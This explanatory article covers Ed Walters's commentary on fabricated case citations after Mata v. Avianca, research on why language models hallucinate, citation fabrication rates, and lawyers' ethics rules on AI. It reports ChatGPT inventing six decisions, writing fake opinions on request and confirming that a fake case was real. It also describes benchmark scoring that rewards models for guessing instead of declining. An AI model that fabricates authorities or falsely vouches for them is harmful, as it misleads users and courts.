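# Ed Walters on AI-Fabricated Case Citations after Mata v. Avianca

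## Who Ed Walters is and what happened in Mata v. Avianca

Ed Walters is an American lawyer and legal publisher who co-founded Fastcase, an online service for finding court decisions and statutes. Since 2023 he has used podcasts and bar association events to explain why chatbots give lawyers court decisions that do not exist. Most lawyers first heard of the problem through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in the federal court in Manhattan. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

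By early June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 265 or 289 times, depending on the research service, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The scholar Damien Charlotin's database then held 1,058 American cases with reported improper use of generative AI in a court filing.

### From Fastcase to Clio

According to the podcast Lawyers Who Learn, Walters practiced at the law firm Covington & Burling before he and Phil Rosenthal started Fastcase in 2000. Fastcase competed with Westlaw and LexisNexis, which were established and expensive. It grew by selling subscriptions to bar associations, which passed the service on to their member lawyers. Walters said on the Lawyerist Podcast in 2023 that these subscriptions covered 47 bar associations "out of the 50" and more than 1.2 million lawyers.

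In spring 2023, Fastcase merged with vLex, a legal publisher that began in Spain, and Walters became chief strategy officer of the combined company. Clio, which sells software for running law offices, acquired Fastcase in 2025, according to Georgetown Law. Walters is now Clio's vice president for legal innovation and strategy.

He has therefore sold legal research tools the whole time he has been telling lawyers not to do their research with ChatGPT. He does not hide this commercial interest. On the Institute for Justice's *Short Circuit 313* (2024), a podcast about the federal appeals courts, he described vLex's AI assistant, Vincent, as "just the best one" of its kind, and later said, "I'm not even trying to sell it." His interest does not make his claims about chatbots wrong, but his comparisons between those products and his own need outside evidence.

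His academic work on the subject predates ChatGPT. In a 2019 interview with the North Carolina Bar Association, he mentioned teaching a course called The Law of Robots at Georgetown and at Cornell's New York campus. He has since added a course on generative AI in legal practice at the University of Chicago. Clio's *About Ed Walters* also lists "The Model Rules of Autonomous Conduct", an article on the ethical responsibilities of lawyers and AI that appeared in the *Georgia State University Law Review* in 2019, four years before *Mata*.

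### Citations and what depends on them

American courts decide cases largely by following earlier decisions, so lawyers have to cite those decisions when they argue about what the law is. Citations follow a fixed format. One from *Mata* reads "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". It lists the parties, the volume (925) of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, the page (1339), the court (the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit) and the year. Anyone with access to the volume or a database can look up a cited decision and check whether it supports the argument, as opposing lawyers and judges do.

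No such decision exists. The *Federal Reporter* citation belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next words and so generate writing. When such a model presents something false as fact, people in the field call the output a hallucination. In law, a fabricated citation is a hallucinated reference to a decision that does not exist, or a hallucinated quotation that the cited decision does not contain.

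Fabricated citations harm others besides the lawyer who files them. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that the opponent spends time and money exposing the fake, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. He also worried about judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote. Finally, he warned that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it was real.

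### The suit and the invented cases

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. The flight was in August 2019, according to *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, a *New York Times* article by Benjamin Weiser and Nate Schweber (2023). Mata first sued in a New York state court in July 2020. According to the defense brief on sanctions, *Memorandum of Law by Non-Parties Stephen A. Schwartz* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), Avianca's bankruptcy then froze the suit. When the bankruptcy ended, the two sides agreed to drop the case so that Mata could file it again, which he did on 2 February 2022.

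Avianca moved the new suit to federal court and, in January 2023, asked Castel to dismiss it as too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives a passenger two years to sue, and roughly two and a half years had passed by the second filing. Mata's lawyers could argue either that New York's three-year limit applied or that the bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the treaty's two-year limit.

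Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practiced for about 30 years, almost entirely on injury and workers' compensation claims in state courts and agencies. He wasn't licensed to appear in this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers for him. Schwartz had learned of ChatGPT from his college-aged children and from news articles, and he thought it was "a super search engine".

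Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had tolled the limit, rather than asking what the law was. ChatGPT did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, "the chatbot complied by making them up," in Castel's words.

LoDuca filed the result on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury. He had checked it for style and grammar but had not read any of the decisions it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the filing. Castel searched for the decisions himself, could not find them either, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine. LoDuca won extra time by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away.

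Their 25 April filing made the brief notorious. Two of the nine decisions were genuine, and they said a third could not be located. For the other six (*Varghese*, *Miller*, *Petersen*, *Shaboon*, *Martinez* and *Durden*), Schwartz had gone back to ChatGPT, asked for copies, and attached what it wrote. The documents had captions, docket numbers and the names of real judges, but the text was incoherent. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's complaint about being bumped from an overbooked flight out of Bangkok. *Petersen* cites itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish".

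Most retellings say that Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and that it said yes and told him he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The exchange happened, but its date is in dispute. In his affidavit of 25 May, the first admission by anyone on his side that the cases were bogus, Schwartz strongly suggested that the answer had misled him before he filed. In his declaration of 6 June, he said he asked the question after 4 May, when Castel had already ordered LoDuca to explain himself and Schwartz already suspected the truth. The brief by Maulsby and colleagues contains both versions, a few pages apart. Walters told the earlier version on the Institute for Justice podcast, saying that Schwartz went back to the chatbot as soon as the court complained and accepted its answer. Castel did not settle the date, but he counted the shifting accounts against Schwartz.

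### Bad faith and the penalty

Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires whoever signs a filing to have made a reasonable inquiry into it. When the opposing side asks for a sanction, carelessness can be enough to justify one. Castel had raised the matter himself, so he had to find subjective bad faith, which is much harder to establish.

The defense argued that bad faith required actual knowledge that the cases were false, and that Schwartz lacked it. Castel answered with the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which treats a person as knowing something if he is aware that it is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* without finding it. He had read Avianca's brief, and he understood from the April orders that the court could not find the cases either. LoDuca had made no inquiry and had lied about the vacation.

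Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. He said the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca's March brief or his April orders. He also saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. The finding of bad faith against Schwartz therefore rests mainly on what he did after others began asking where the cases were.

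Castel imposed the $5,000 penalty jointly on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The firm said it would comply but disputed the finding, calling the episode "a good-faith mistake", according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Mata lost his suit because he had filed it too late.

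Castel attached *Varghese* to his opinion as an exhibit, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis still loaded the full text into their databases, with links from its citations, and took a few days to remove it.

### The Fastcase account

Schwartz's firm was a Fastcase customer and had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account. When Schwartz began his research, the firm's Fastcase account gave him only limited access to federal cases. He testified that he tried Fastcase first, couldn't find what he needed, and turned to ChatGPT as a "last resort".

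The reason for the limited access is less clear. Maulsby and colleagues blamed a billing error that had switched off the federal database without the firm's knowledge, and Legal Dive reported that explanation at the time. They did not say whose error it was. They qualified the claim in a footnote to their brief, which says the firm could still open some federal cases, which is how Schwartz obtained the two genuine decisions, but could not run full searches. The legal commentator David Lat (2025), in *A Major Law Firm's ChatGPT Fail*, attributed the limited access to the type of subscription the firm had. Castel's findings are consistent with either explanation. He recorded the limited access without giving a cause, and he listed "an expanded Fastcase subscription" among the firm's remedies. The billing error has the better source, a declaration by the firm's sole equity partner, though he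 had an obvious reason to blame an error rather than a cheap plan.

The gap explains why Schwartz used ChatGPT, but it does much less to explain why he filed what it gave him. He knew of free websites where he could type in a citation and read the decision, and his lawyers conceded that he could have used Westlaw at a bar association library.

Neither Walters nor Fastcase seems to have commented publicly on the account, and Legal Dive's story includes no response from the company. Walters discussed Schwartz on the Lawyerist Podcast in June 2023 and on the Institute for Justice podcast in March 2024, both times without mentioning that Schwartz's firm used his product. In the second, he asked whether Schwartz, once challenged, had gone into "Fastcase or Westlaw or Lexis to try and find the cases", and answered, "He does not." He was wrong about Fastcase, where Schwartz found the two real decisions,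 and the firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account. A vendor may have good reasons not to discuss a customer's subscription, but Walters's listeners heard about Fastcase only as a place where Schwartz should have looked.

### Walters's main statements

- **June 2023.** Interview on the Lawyerist Podcast, published on 29 June, a week after Castel's ruling.
- **September 2023.** Talk at a D.C. Bar summit on AI and chatbots, which John Murph (2023), in *Attorneys Examine the Good, the Bad, and the Unknown About AI Use*, reported. Walters called ChatGPT a "mansplainer".
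- **March 2024.** The Institute for Justice podcast, recorded on 1 March, his fullest account of both the technology and the case.
- **March 2025.** "Re-Regulating UPL in the Age of AI" in the American Bar Association's *Law Practice Magazine* (UPL is the unauthorized practice of law), and a keynote, "AI & the Future of Legal Work", at the LawDroid AI Conference.
- **October 2025.** A talk on preparing law firms for generative AI at ClioCon on 17 October, and one at Harvard Law School on 23 October about legal AI and two large business deals.
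- **2026.** Nothing in Clio's list of his writings and talks, where the latest entry is a presentation of 4 December 2025.

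## Why chatbots invent cases

Walters gave the same explanation on the Lawyerist Podcast in 2023 and, at more length, on the Institute for Justice podcast in 2024. He calls large language models "completion engines", not "truth engines", because they only predict likely words. A model does well at planning a vacation in Helsinki because many different itineraries would serve. But if someone asks how many federal cases deal with some subject, only one number is right, and the model writes something that resembles an answer without looking that number up.

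Walters thinks older software left lawyers unprepared for invented cases. When a search in Fastcase, Westlaw or Lexis matches nothing, the user sees a message that there are no results. Chatbots, he says, "don't ever have an end to the rope". They return a complete and confident answer anyway, and the citations Schwartz received were in perfect legal form. Walters has some sympathy for lawyers who believed such an answer the first time they saw one, but not for citing cases in court filings without reading them.

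Walters gave two of his examples in the 2023 interview. The first was a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. It will give a confident answer about whether to have a tumor removed, but nobody should mistake that for medical advice. The second came from his own use of ChatGPT. He pasted in a long list of books and asked for it in alphabetical order, and ChatGPT put a title beginning with M last, after Z. When he asked why, it replied that M is the last letter of the alphabet, and it changed its answer only when he asked whether it was sure.

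### The *Varghese* citation, part by part

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the best known of the invented cases in *Mata*, shows how much of a fabricated decision can be accurate. Castel looked up its parts one by one and asked the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit to search that court's records.

| Part | What ChatGPT wrote | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese, a passenger, against China Southern Airlines | The airline is real, but the court has had no party named Varghese since its electronic records began in 2010 |
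| Volume and page | 925 F.3d 1339 | A page inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins at 1291 |
| Court and year | Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | *J.D. v. Azar* is from 2019, but from the D.C. Circuit |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum, Higginbotham | Jordan and Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit, Higginbotham on the Fifth |

Almost every part is real or could be. They just don't belong together.

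The citations within "Varghese" contain the same kind of error. In his order of 4 May 2023, Castel listed four cited cases that do not exist under the names given, though all four citations lead to real Eleventh Circuit rulings. *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, for instance, has the volume, page, court and year of *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. Another of the four, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shares its name with a Supreme Court decision about air travel at 516 U.S. 217. ChatGPT put it at 516 F.3d 1237, which is the right volume number in the wrong series of books. These details support Walters, because a program that writes each piece to fit the pieces before it could easily make mistakes that a search engine doesn't.

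Six other decisions cited in "Varghese", three of them from the Supreme Court, have the right name, volume and page, even though they don't support the argument or don't contain the quoted words. Walters's account leaves open why a model that merely strings likely words together would get any of these citations right.

### Why likely text is usually true, and when it isn't

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for both the real cases chatbots cite and the ones they invent. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has an interest in how people understand its failures. But the core of their argument is a mathematical proof that others can check.

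During pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Spelling, grammar and much general knowledge follow regular patterns or come up constantly, so the likely continuation is usually correct. The model's probabilities also carry information about truth. Before its later training, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions: of the answers it rated 70% likely, roughly 70% were correct. A Magic 8 Ball's answers carry no such information, so Walters's comparison understates the abilities of the models he was describing.

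Language models have trouble with facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays, which can't be worked out from a name, so a model has to learn them from its training text. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

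Kalai and colleagues borrow a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often this will happen. Suppose you note every birthday mentioned in a pile of documents. If many appear only once, there are probably many more that you haven't seen. The share that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new to you. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model fresh from pretraining will get such facts wrong at least about that often. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, we should expect false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. A single mention therefore suggests thin coverage, though the proof doesn't show that the model will get those particular birthdays wrong.

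Behind this lies a more general result, which compares writing statements with judging them. Give a model an even mix of true and false statements and have it sort them, counting as "true" whatever it rates above a set probability. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − miscalibration

When the training text never mentions a person's birthday, sorting right dates from wrong ones is guesswork, with an error rate of one half. The first term is twice that rate, or 1. The second term is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the third is small for a calibrated model. Nearly every date the model writes will therefore be wrong.

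Page numbers in law reports, like birthdays, can't be worked out from other facts. Knowing that a case involves a passenger and an airline doesn't help a model predict that it starts on page 1339. Lawyers cite leading Supreme Court decisions constantly, which probably explains why "Varghese" gives the right page for some of them. A minor ruling may appear in the training text once or never, so the model has only the general pattern of a citation to follow.

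In 2023 Walters also blamed the training data, calling the web "a source full of misinformation and racism and bias". He expected more from models that learn from judicial opinions and statutes, of which his company owned a very large collection. But the proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes error-free training text, and the model still produces false statements. Better legal data would cover more cases and remove some mistakes, but it would not stop a model from inventing others. Walters had a sounder idea in the same interview, where he said his company was working on a way to compare a model's output with real cases and statutes.

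Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the patterns of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words. They don't blame next-word prediction itself, and they point out that people also produce one word at a time.

### Why models guess

A model could still avoid inventing cases by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never hallucinate because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. After pretraining, companies put their models through a second stage, post-training, partly to reduce false statements. But they also want high scores on the standard tests the industry uses to rank models. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit.

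On a 100-question test, a model might reliably answer 60 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It scores 60 if it declines to answer those 40. If it guesses, it gains about 10 points and loses none for the 30 or so false answers, so it scores about 70 and ranks higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose giving each question a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The same 40 guesses would then earn 10 points and lose 90, leaving the guesser at −20, while the cautious model stays at 60. A guess with a 75% chance of being right breaks even on average, since 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3, and a less certain guess loses points on average.

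OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking based only on correct answers would put the older model first despite its much higher error rate.

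A chatbot can be made to decline questions it can't answer. Walters accurately described the ChatGPT of 2023 and early 2024, but its habit of always answering came at least partly from how companies trained and graded their models. His remark that these models "aren't made to answer questions" is nearly the opposite of the truth for the finished product, because companies train them hard to answer questions, including many that the models should decline.

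Progress has been uneven since OpenAI's researchers published their diagnosis in 2025. The testing company Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The website Live in the Future gives the 2026 results as 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly, so it gave about 37 wrong answers per hundred questions and declined about 6.

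### How often ChatGPT makes up cases

The best measurements for legal citations come from Princeton. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They took court filings that contained fabricated citations and inferred the requests that might have produced them, such as one for an objection to a judge's refusal to waive court fees. They gave the same 92 requests to every model and checked the resulting 8,000-odd citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as fabricated if it led to no case or to a case with a different name, as with *Varghese*.

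GPT-3.5, the oldest model, fabricated about 25% of its citations. An early version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%. The rate then rose again, reaching 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

At a fabrication rate of 6.57%, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one fabricated case, if each citation is an independent risk. The same calculation gives 12% for the GPT-4o version and 94% for GPT-3.5. Fabrications may well cluster in difficult briefs, in which case fewer briefs would contain any, but those would contain several. Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for propositions they don't support, so the full error rate is higher.

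Liu and colleagues also looked at which cases the models cite. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations. For the GPT-4o models the median fell as low as 105, and newer models put more citations into each document. Kalai and colleagues would expect more fabrication when models cite obscure cases. Yet an early GPT-4o had the lowest fabrication rate, so a model can cite a wide range of cases without inventing many. Liu and colleagues don't establish why GPT-5.1 did worse.

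When his 2023 interviewer said ChatGPT might possibly be right, Walters replied, "So could flipping a coin." These figures all fit badly with that comparison, since even GPT-3.5 named a real case about three times in four. The newer models' greater accuracy arguably makes them more dangerous to a careless lawyer, who can check several citations, find them all genuine and stop there.

### Chatbots that search

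In 2023 Walters limited his claim to language models as companies then built them, which proved wise, because ChatGPT and its rivals can now search the web and read what they find before they answer. This is essentially retrieval-augmented generation, the two-step method he presented in 2024 as the advantage of specialized legal tools.

Liu and colleagues measured how well models with such access check citations, though not how well they write briefs. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had several models look for them. Without tools, GPT-5 found 58% of the errors. With web search and access to CourtListener, it found 84%, including every nonexistent citation and every case name that didn't match the cited page. The nonexistent citations were easy to catch because the researchers had assigned them to series of law reports that do not exist. The mismatched names are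 a better test because *Varghese* was a fabrication of that kind. GPT-5 also wrongly flagged a quarter of the genuine citations that CourtListener does not hold.

A chatbot with these tools can therefore check whether a case exists, which Walters said the models could not do. It is less clear whether it will do so unprompted while drafting. Liu and colleagues do not mention web search when they describe their drafting experiment, so the 6.57% probably reflects what GPT-5.1 writes from memory. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a general chatbot that drafts legal documents with search switched on.

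There are reasons to expect that figure to be lower but not zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues list retrieval among the effective remedies in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (the *Nature* version of their paper, May 2026), but add that even the best models still hallucinate. As they had argued in 2025, the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. There may have been no cases to find when Schwartz asked for ones on bankruptcy and the time limit.

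A model can also make mistakes about text it has been given. It writes a summary the same way it writes anything else, and having the source text only makes errors less likely. Walters overlooked this in 2023 when he praised the GPT-3.5 summaries in Docket Alarm, his company's service for court records, as reliable because the model was "not statistically trying to generate things". His own book list is a counterexample, since the request included every title. Kalai and colleagues report a similar failure in which DeepSeek-V3, over ten trials, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A later DeepSeek model, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right.

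For now, the answer a person gets depends a good deal on which model they use and whether it searches. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about their study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson want companies to build citation checks into the free models. Failing that, they suggest a free model should decline legal work it can't do well or pass the request to a stronger one.

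## Who is responsible: the lawyer, the tool or the rules

Walters blames Schwartz rather than ChatGPT for what happened in *Mata*. On the Lawyerist Podcast in 2023, he called Schwartz's choice of the wrong tool the "original sin", but said even that tool would have been fine if Schwartz had then read the cases. On the Institute for Justice podcast in 2024, he said he sympathized with Schwartz only "up to a point", because lawyers should "always read the cases, no matter what".

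Walters treated the lawyers' dishonesty as a separate matter. He said in 2023 that Schwartz had lied more than once and that a lack of candor toward the court has nothing to do with AI.

Reading every case is good practical advice. But Castel's finding of bad faith, and therefore the penalty, rested mainly on the candor problem that Walters set aside.

Later courts have also weighed candor heavily. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, collects several examples. A Colorado lawyer noticed the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed a legal intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. The court wrote that they might have faced lighter sanctions if they had disclosed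 their use of AI and apologized when they moved to correct the filing.

### The 2019 article

In *The Model Rules of Autonomous Conduct* (2019), Walters asked how the existing ethics rules for lawyers apply to AI. He reused the article as the handout for a talk at a Wisconsin bar conference, *Now and Into the Future* (2023). The American Bar Association (ABA) writes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and most states base their codes on them. Four of these rules are relevant to fabricated citations, as is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

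| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.1, competence | Lawyers | Adequate knowledge, skill and preparation, including keeping up with relevant technology |
| Model Rule 3.3, candor | Lawyers | No knowingly false statements to a court, and correction of earlier ones |
| Model Rule 5.1, supervision | Partners and supervising lawyers | Reasonable efforts to see that other lawyers follow the rules |
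| Model Rule 5.3, supervision | Partners and supervising lawyers | Reasonable efforts to see that nonlawyers' work is compatible with the lawyer's duties |
| Federal Rule 11 | Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a law license | A reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts |

Walters turned a comment on the competence rule into a formula. Under it, a lawyer who skips a measure breaches the rule if *pd* > *m*, where *p* is the probability that the measure makes a difference, *d* is the money that depends on it and *m* is its cost. For example, a lawyer must make a $100 check that has a 5% chance of saving the client $10,000, because the expected saving is $500.

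He used the formula to argue that lawyers would increasingly have a duty to use AI, at least where it had been shown to work and become common. He was running Fastcase at the time, and the article names several of its products as examples. But the formula supports looking up citations at least as strongly, since doing so takes little effort and can save a client's whole argument.

Walters's argument about supervision has held up best. The Model Rules did not address supervising software, but he reasoned that Rule 5.1 should extend to it. He wrote that a court that receives a false statement presumably would not care whether an associate or a program had drafted it. Judges have reacted much as he expected. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Farris* that the duties of competence and candor "apply no matter the tools attorneys use", according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

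Walters also noted that a law firm owes only "reasonable efforts" and cannot inspect the code of every program it uses. He suggested a safe harbor for firms whose software an industry group had certified as accurate, though no such group existed. That idea is in tension with his later advice, because even a certified tool could invent a case, and somebody would still have to look it up.

### Which supervision rule fits

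Walters has not been consistent about which rule covers AI. In 2023 he cited Rule 5.1, as he had in the article. In 2024 he cited Rule 5.3 and said he had made that argument in the article, but Rule 5.3 appears there only in a comment on unauthorized practice that he quotes.

Rule 5.3 fits software better than Rule 5.1 does. Under Rule 5.1, a supervisor has to see that another lawyer obeys the professional rules, but a program has no license and no professional duties. Rule 5.3 only requires that a nonlawyer's work be compatible with the duties of the lawyer who uses it. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and the comments now cover outside services such as online storage.

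Rule 5.1 still requires partners to supervise the lawyers who use the software. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, the ABA told managers to set clear policies on when their firms may use the technology.

In federal court, Rule 11 makes the comparison with associates and paralegals unnecessary, because whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, however it was written. Judges apply an objective standard, asking whether the signer's inquiry was reasonable, so an honest belief that ChatGPT is a search engine is no excuse. The bad-faith test in *Mata* was an exception. In February 2026 a federal judge in Kansas sanctioned several lawyers for one patent owner for signing briefs with fabricated authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026).

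Rule 3.3 is narrower because it forbids only knowing falsehoods. A lawyer who cites a fake case believing it is real does not break the rule, but he does if he later learns it is fake and does not correct the citation.

### Special rules for AI

Walters sees little need for courts to add their own rules on AI, since the existing rules cover most of the problem. In March 2024 he counted 17 or 18 courts that had issued such local rules. He objected that litigants would have to work out a different disclosure requirement for each court.

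The best-known proposal came from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. It would have required everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. Paul Sherman, an Institute for Justice lawyer who appeared on the podcast with Walters, had written to the court opposing it. He argued that the certificate would make people confess to using AI when the real problem was fake citations, and that judges might hold harmless uses against them. Many lawyers would not know what to certify, because editing programs use AI without making it obvious and a junior colleague's memo may contain AI text.

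The court dropped the plan and instead posted a reminder of lawyers' existing duty to file accurate information. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the plan drew 13 comments, many of which called it unnecessary because of that duty. Yet in the same opinion, issued in February, Elrod described the problem as "getting worse—not better".

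The lawyer in *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh, filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the court asked for her sources, she named several databases, including vLex. The court did not find that vLex had produced any of the errors. It fined her $2,500, partly because she was evasive about using AI even when asked directly. A lawyer who would evade a court's direct question might have ticked the box on a certificate just as carelessly.

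Sherman's objections are much weaker against a rule that requires everyone to verify citations, whatever tools they use. UNC Law Library mentions that one state changed its court rules in 2026 to require verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A single statewide rule also avoids the patchwork that bothered Walters. The Ninth Circuit has taken a more targeted approach, ordering the firm it sanctioned in June 2026 to certify its filings for two years.

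In October 2025, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn suggested in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that every court require lawyers to declare that they understand that AI can make mistakes and have taught their staff about it. She also wants every state bar to require training on AI research tools. She hopes to reach lawyers before they file fake cases, though she expects some to sign the declaration and file them anyway.

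Nobody yet knows how well such measures work. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* calls for national figures on AI sanctions, partly to find out whether disclosure orders deter anyone. It also raises the idea of a "Hyperlink Rule" to make lawyers check their citations. A fabricated case would be easy to spot if lawyers had to link each case they cite.

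Other lawyers think the professional rules need a deeper change. Herrmann (2017), in *The Rules of Professional Conduct Will Have to Change*, argued that the profession would need ethical rules for the technology itself. Swisher, in *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, objects that the present system assumes humans will practice law, whereas he expects AI to do most legal work. This is a serious objection to relying on supervision for all legal services, but it is weaker for court filings, as long as a person signs them. Walters was more cautious in 2019 than on the podcast. He wrote that some of the Model Rules might need updating, that consumers would need new protections, and that AI tools should be able to explain their conclusions to lawyers and judges.

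### What the case counts show

Sherman predicted in 2024 that the growing pains would be fairly short, because lawyers would see others punished and be more careful. They have lasted longer. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill counted the American entries in Damien Charlotin's database that involved lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026. The penalties are mostly modest. Only 158 of the 587 entries carry a dollar figure, and the median is $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* had to pay.

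Worldwide, Charlotin's database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He counts warnings as well as sanctions, and he cannot count fakes that no court noticed. The totals therefore don't measure how often lawyers who use AI get into trouble.

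The number of cases may have begun to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. The decline may shrink as Charlotin adds older decisions. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, it now holds 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it held at the end of 2025.

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he thinks hallucinations are mostly a technical problem. He has built his own citation checker, so he too has a commercial interest. If he is right, lawyers may be filing fewer fake cases without having become more careful. That would support Walters's advice about choosing the right tool more than it would support his confidence in the existing rules.

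### Small firms and large ones

Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's data to find out which lawyers were getting caught. She examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025, involving 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Of the 34 cases that identified an AI tool, 18 involved ChatGPT.

These figures do not prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn did not compare them with the share of all lawyers who work in such firms or with how many court papers those lawyers file. But she points to heavy caseloads and too little support, and a solo lawyer has no colleague to catch a mistake. Walters is right that these lawyers must answer for their filings, though they are also the ones who find it hardest to read every case.

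Larger firms have more people to check the work but still make these mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading firms, had policies and training on AI, yet it submitted a court filing with errors in 2026. In May that year, the international firm Pinsent Masons reported itself to the English solicitors' regulator over hallucinations in a court case, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026).

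The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how a court can divide blame between a lawyer and his firm. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the brief's false account of the cases in place. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports that in November 2026 the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm. The result resembles the standard in Rule 5.1, which requires a firm to make reasonable efforts but not to guarantee that they succeed.

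### People without lawyers

Most of the American cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill found that self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of 1,492 entries in October 2026, or 59%. The share was about the same a year earlier, when Pfefferkorn counted 160 such cases and 114 involving lawyers. The Model Rules do not bind self-represented litigants, and Pfefferkorn points out that training lawyers will not help them.

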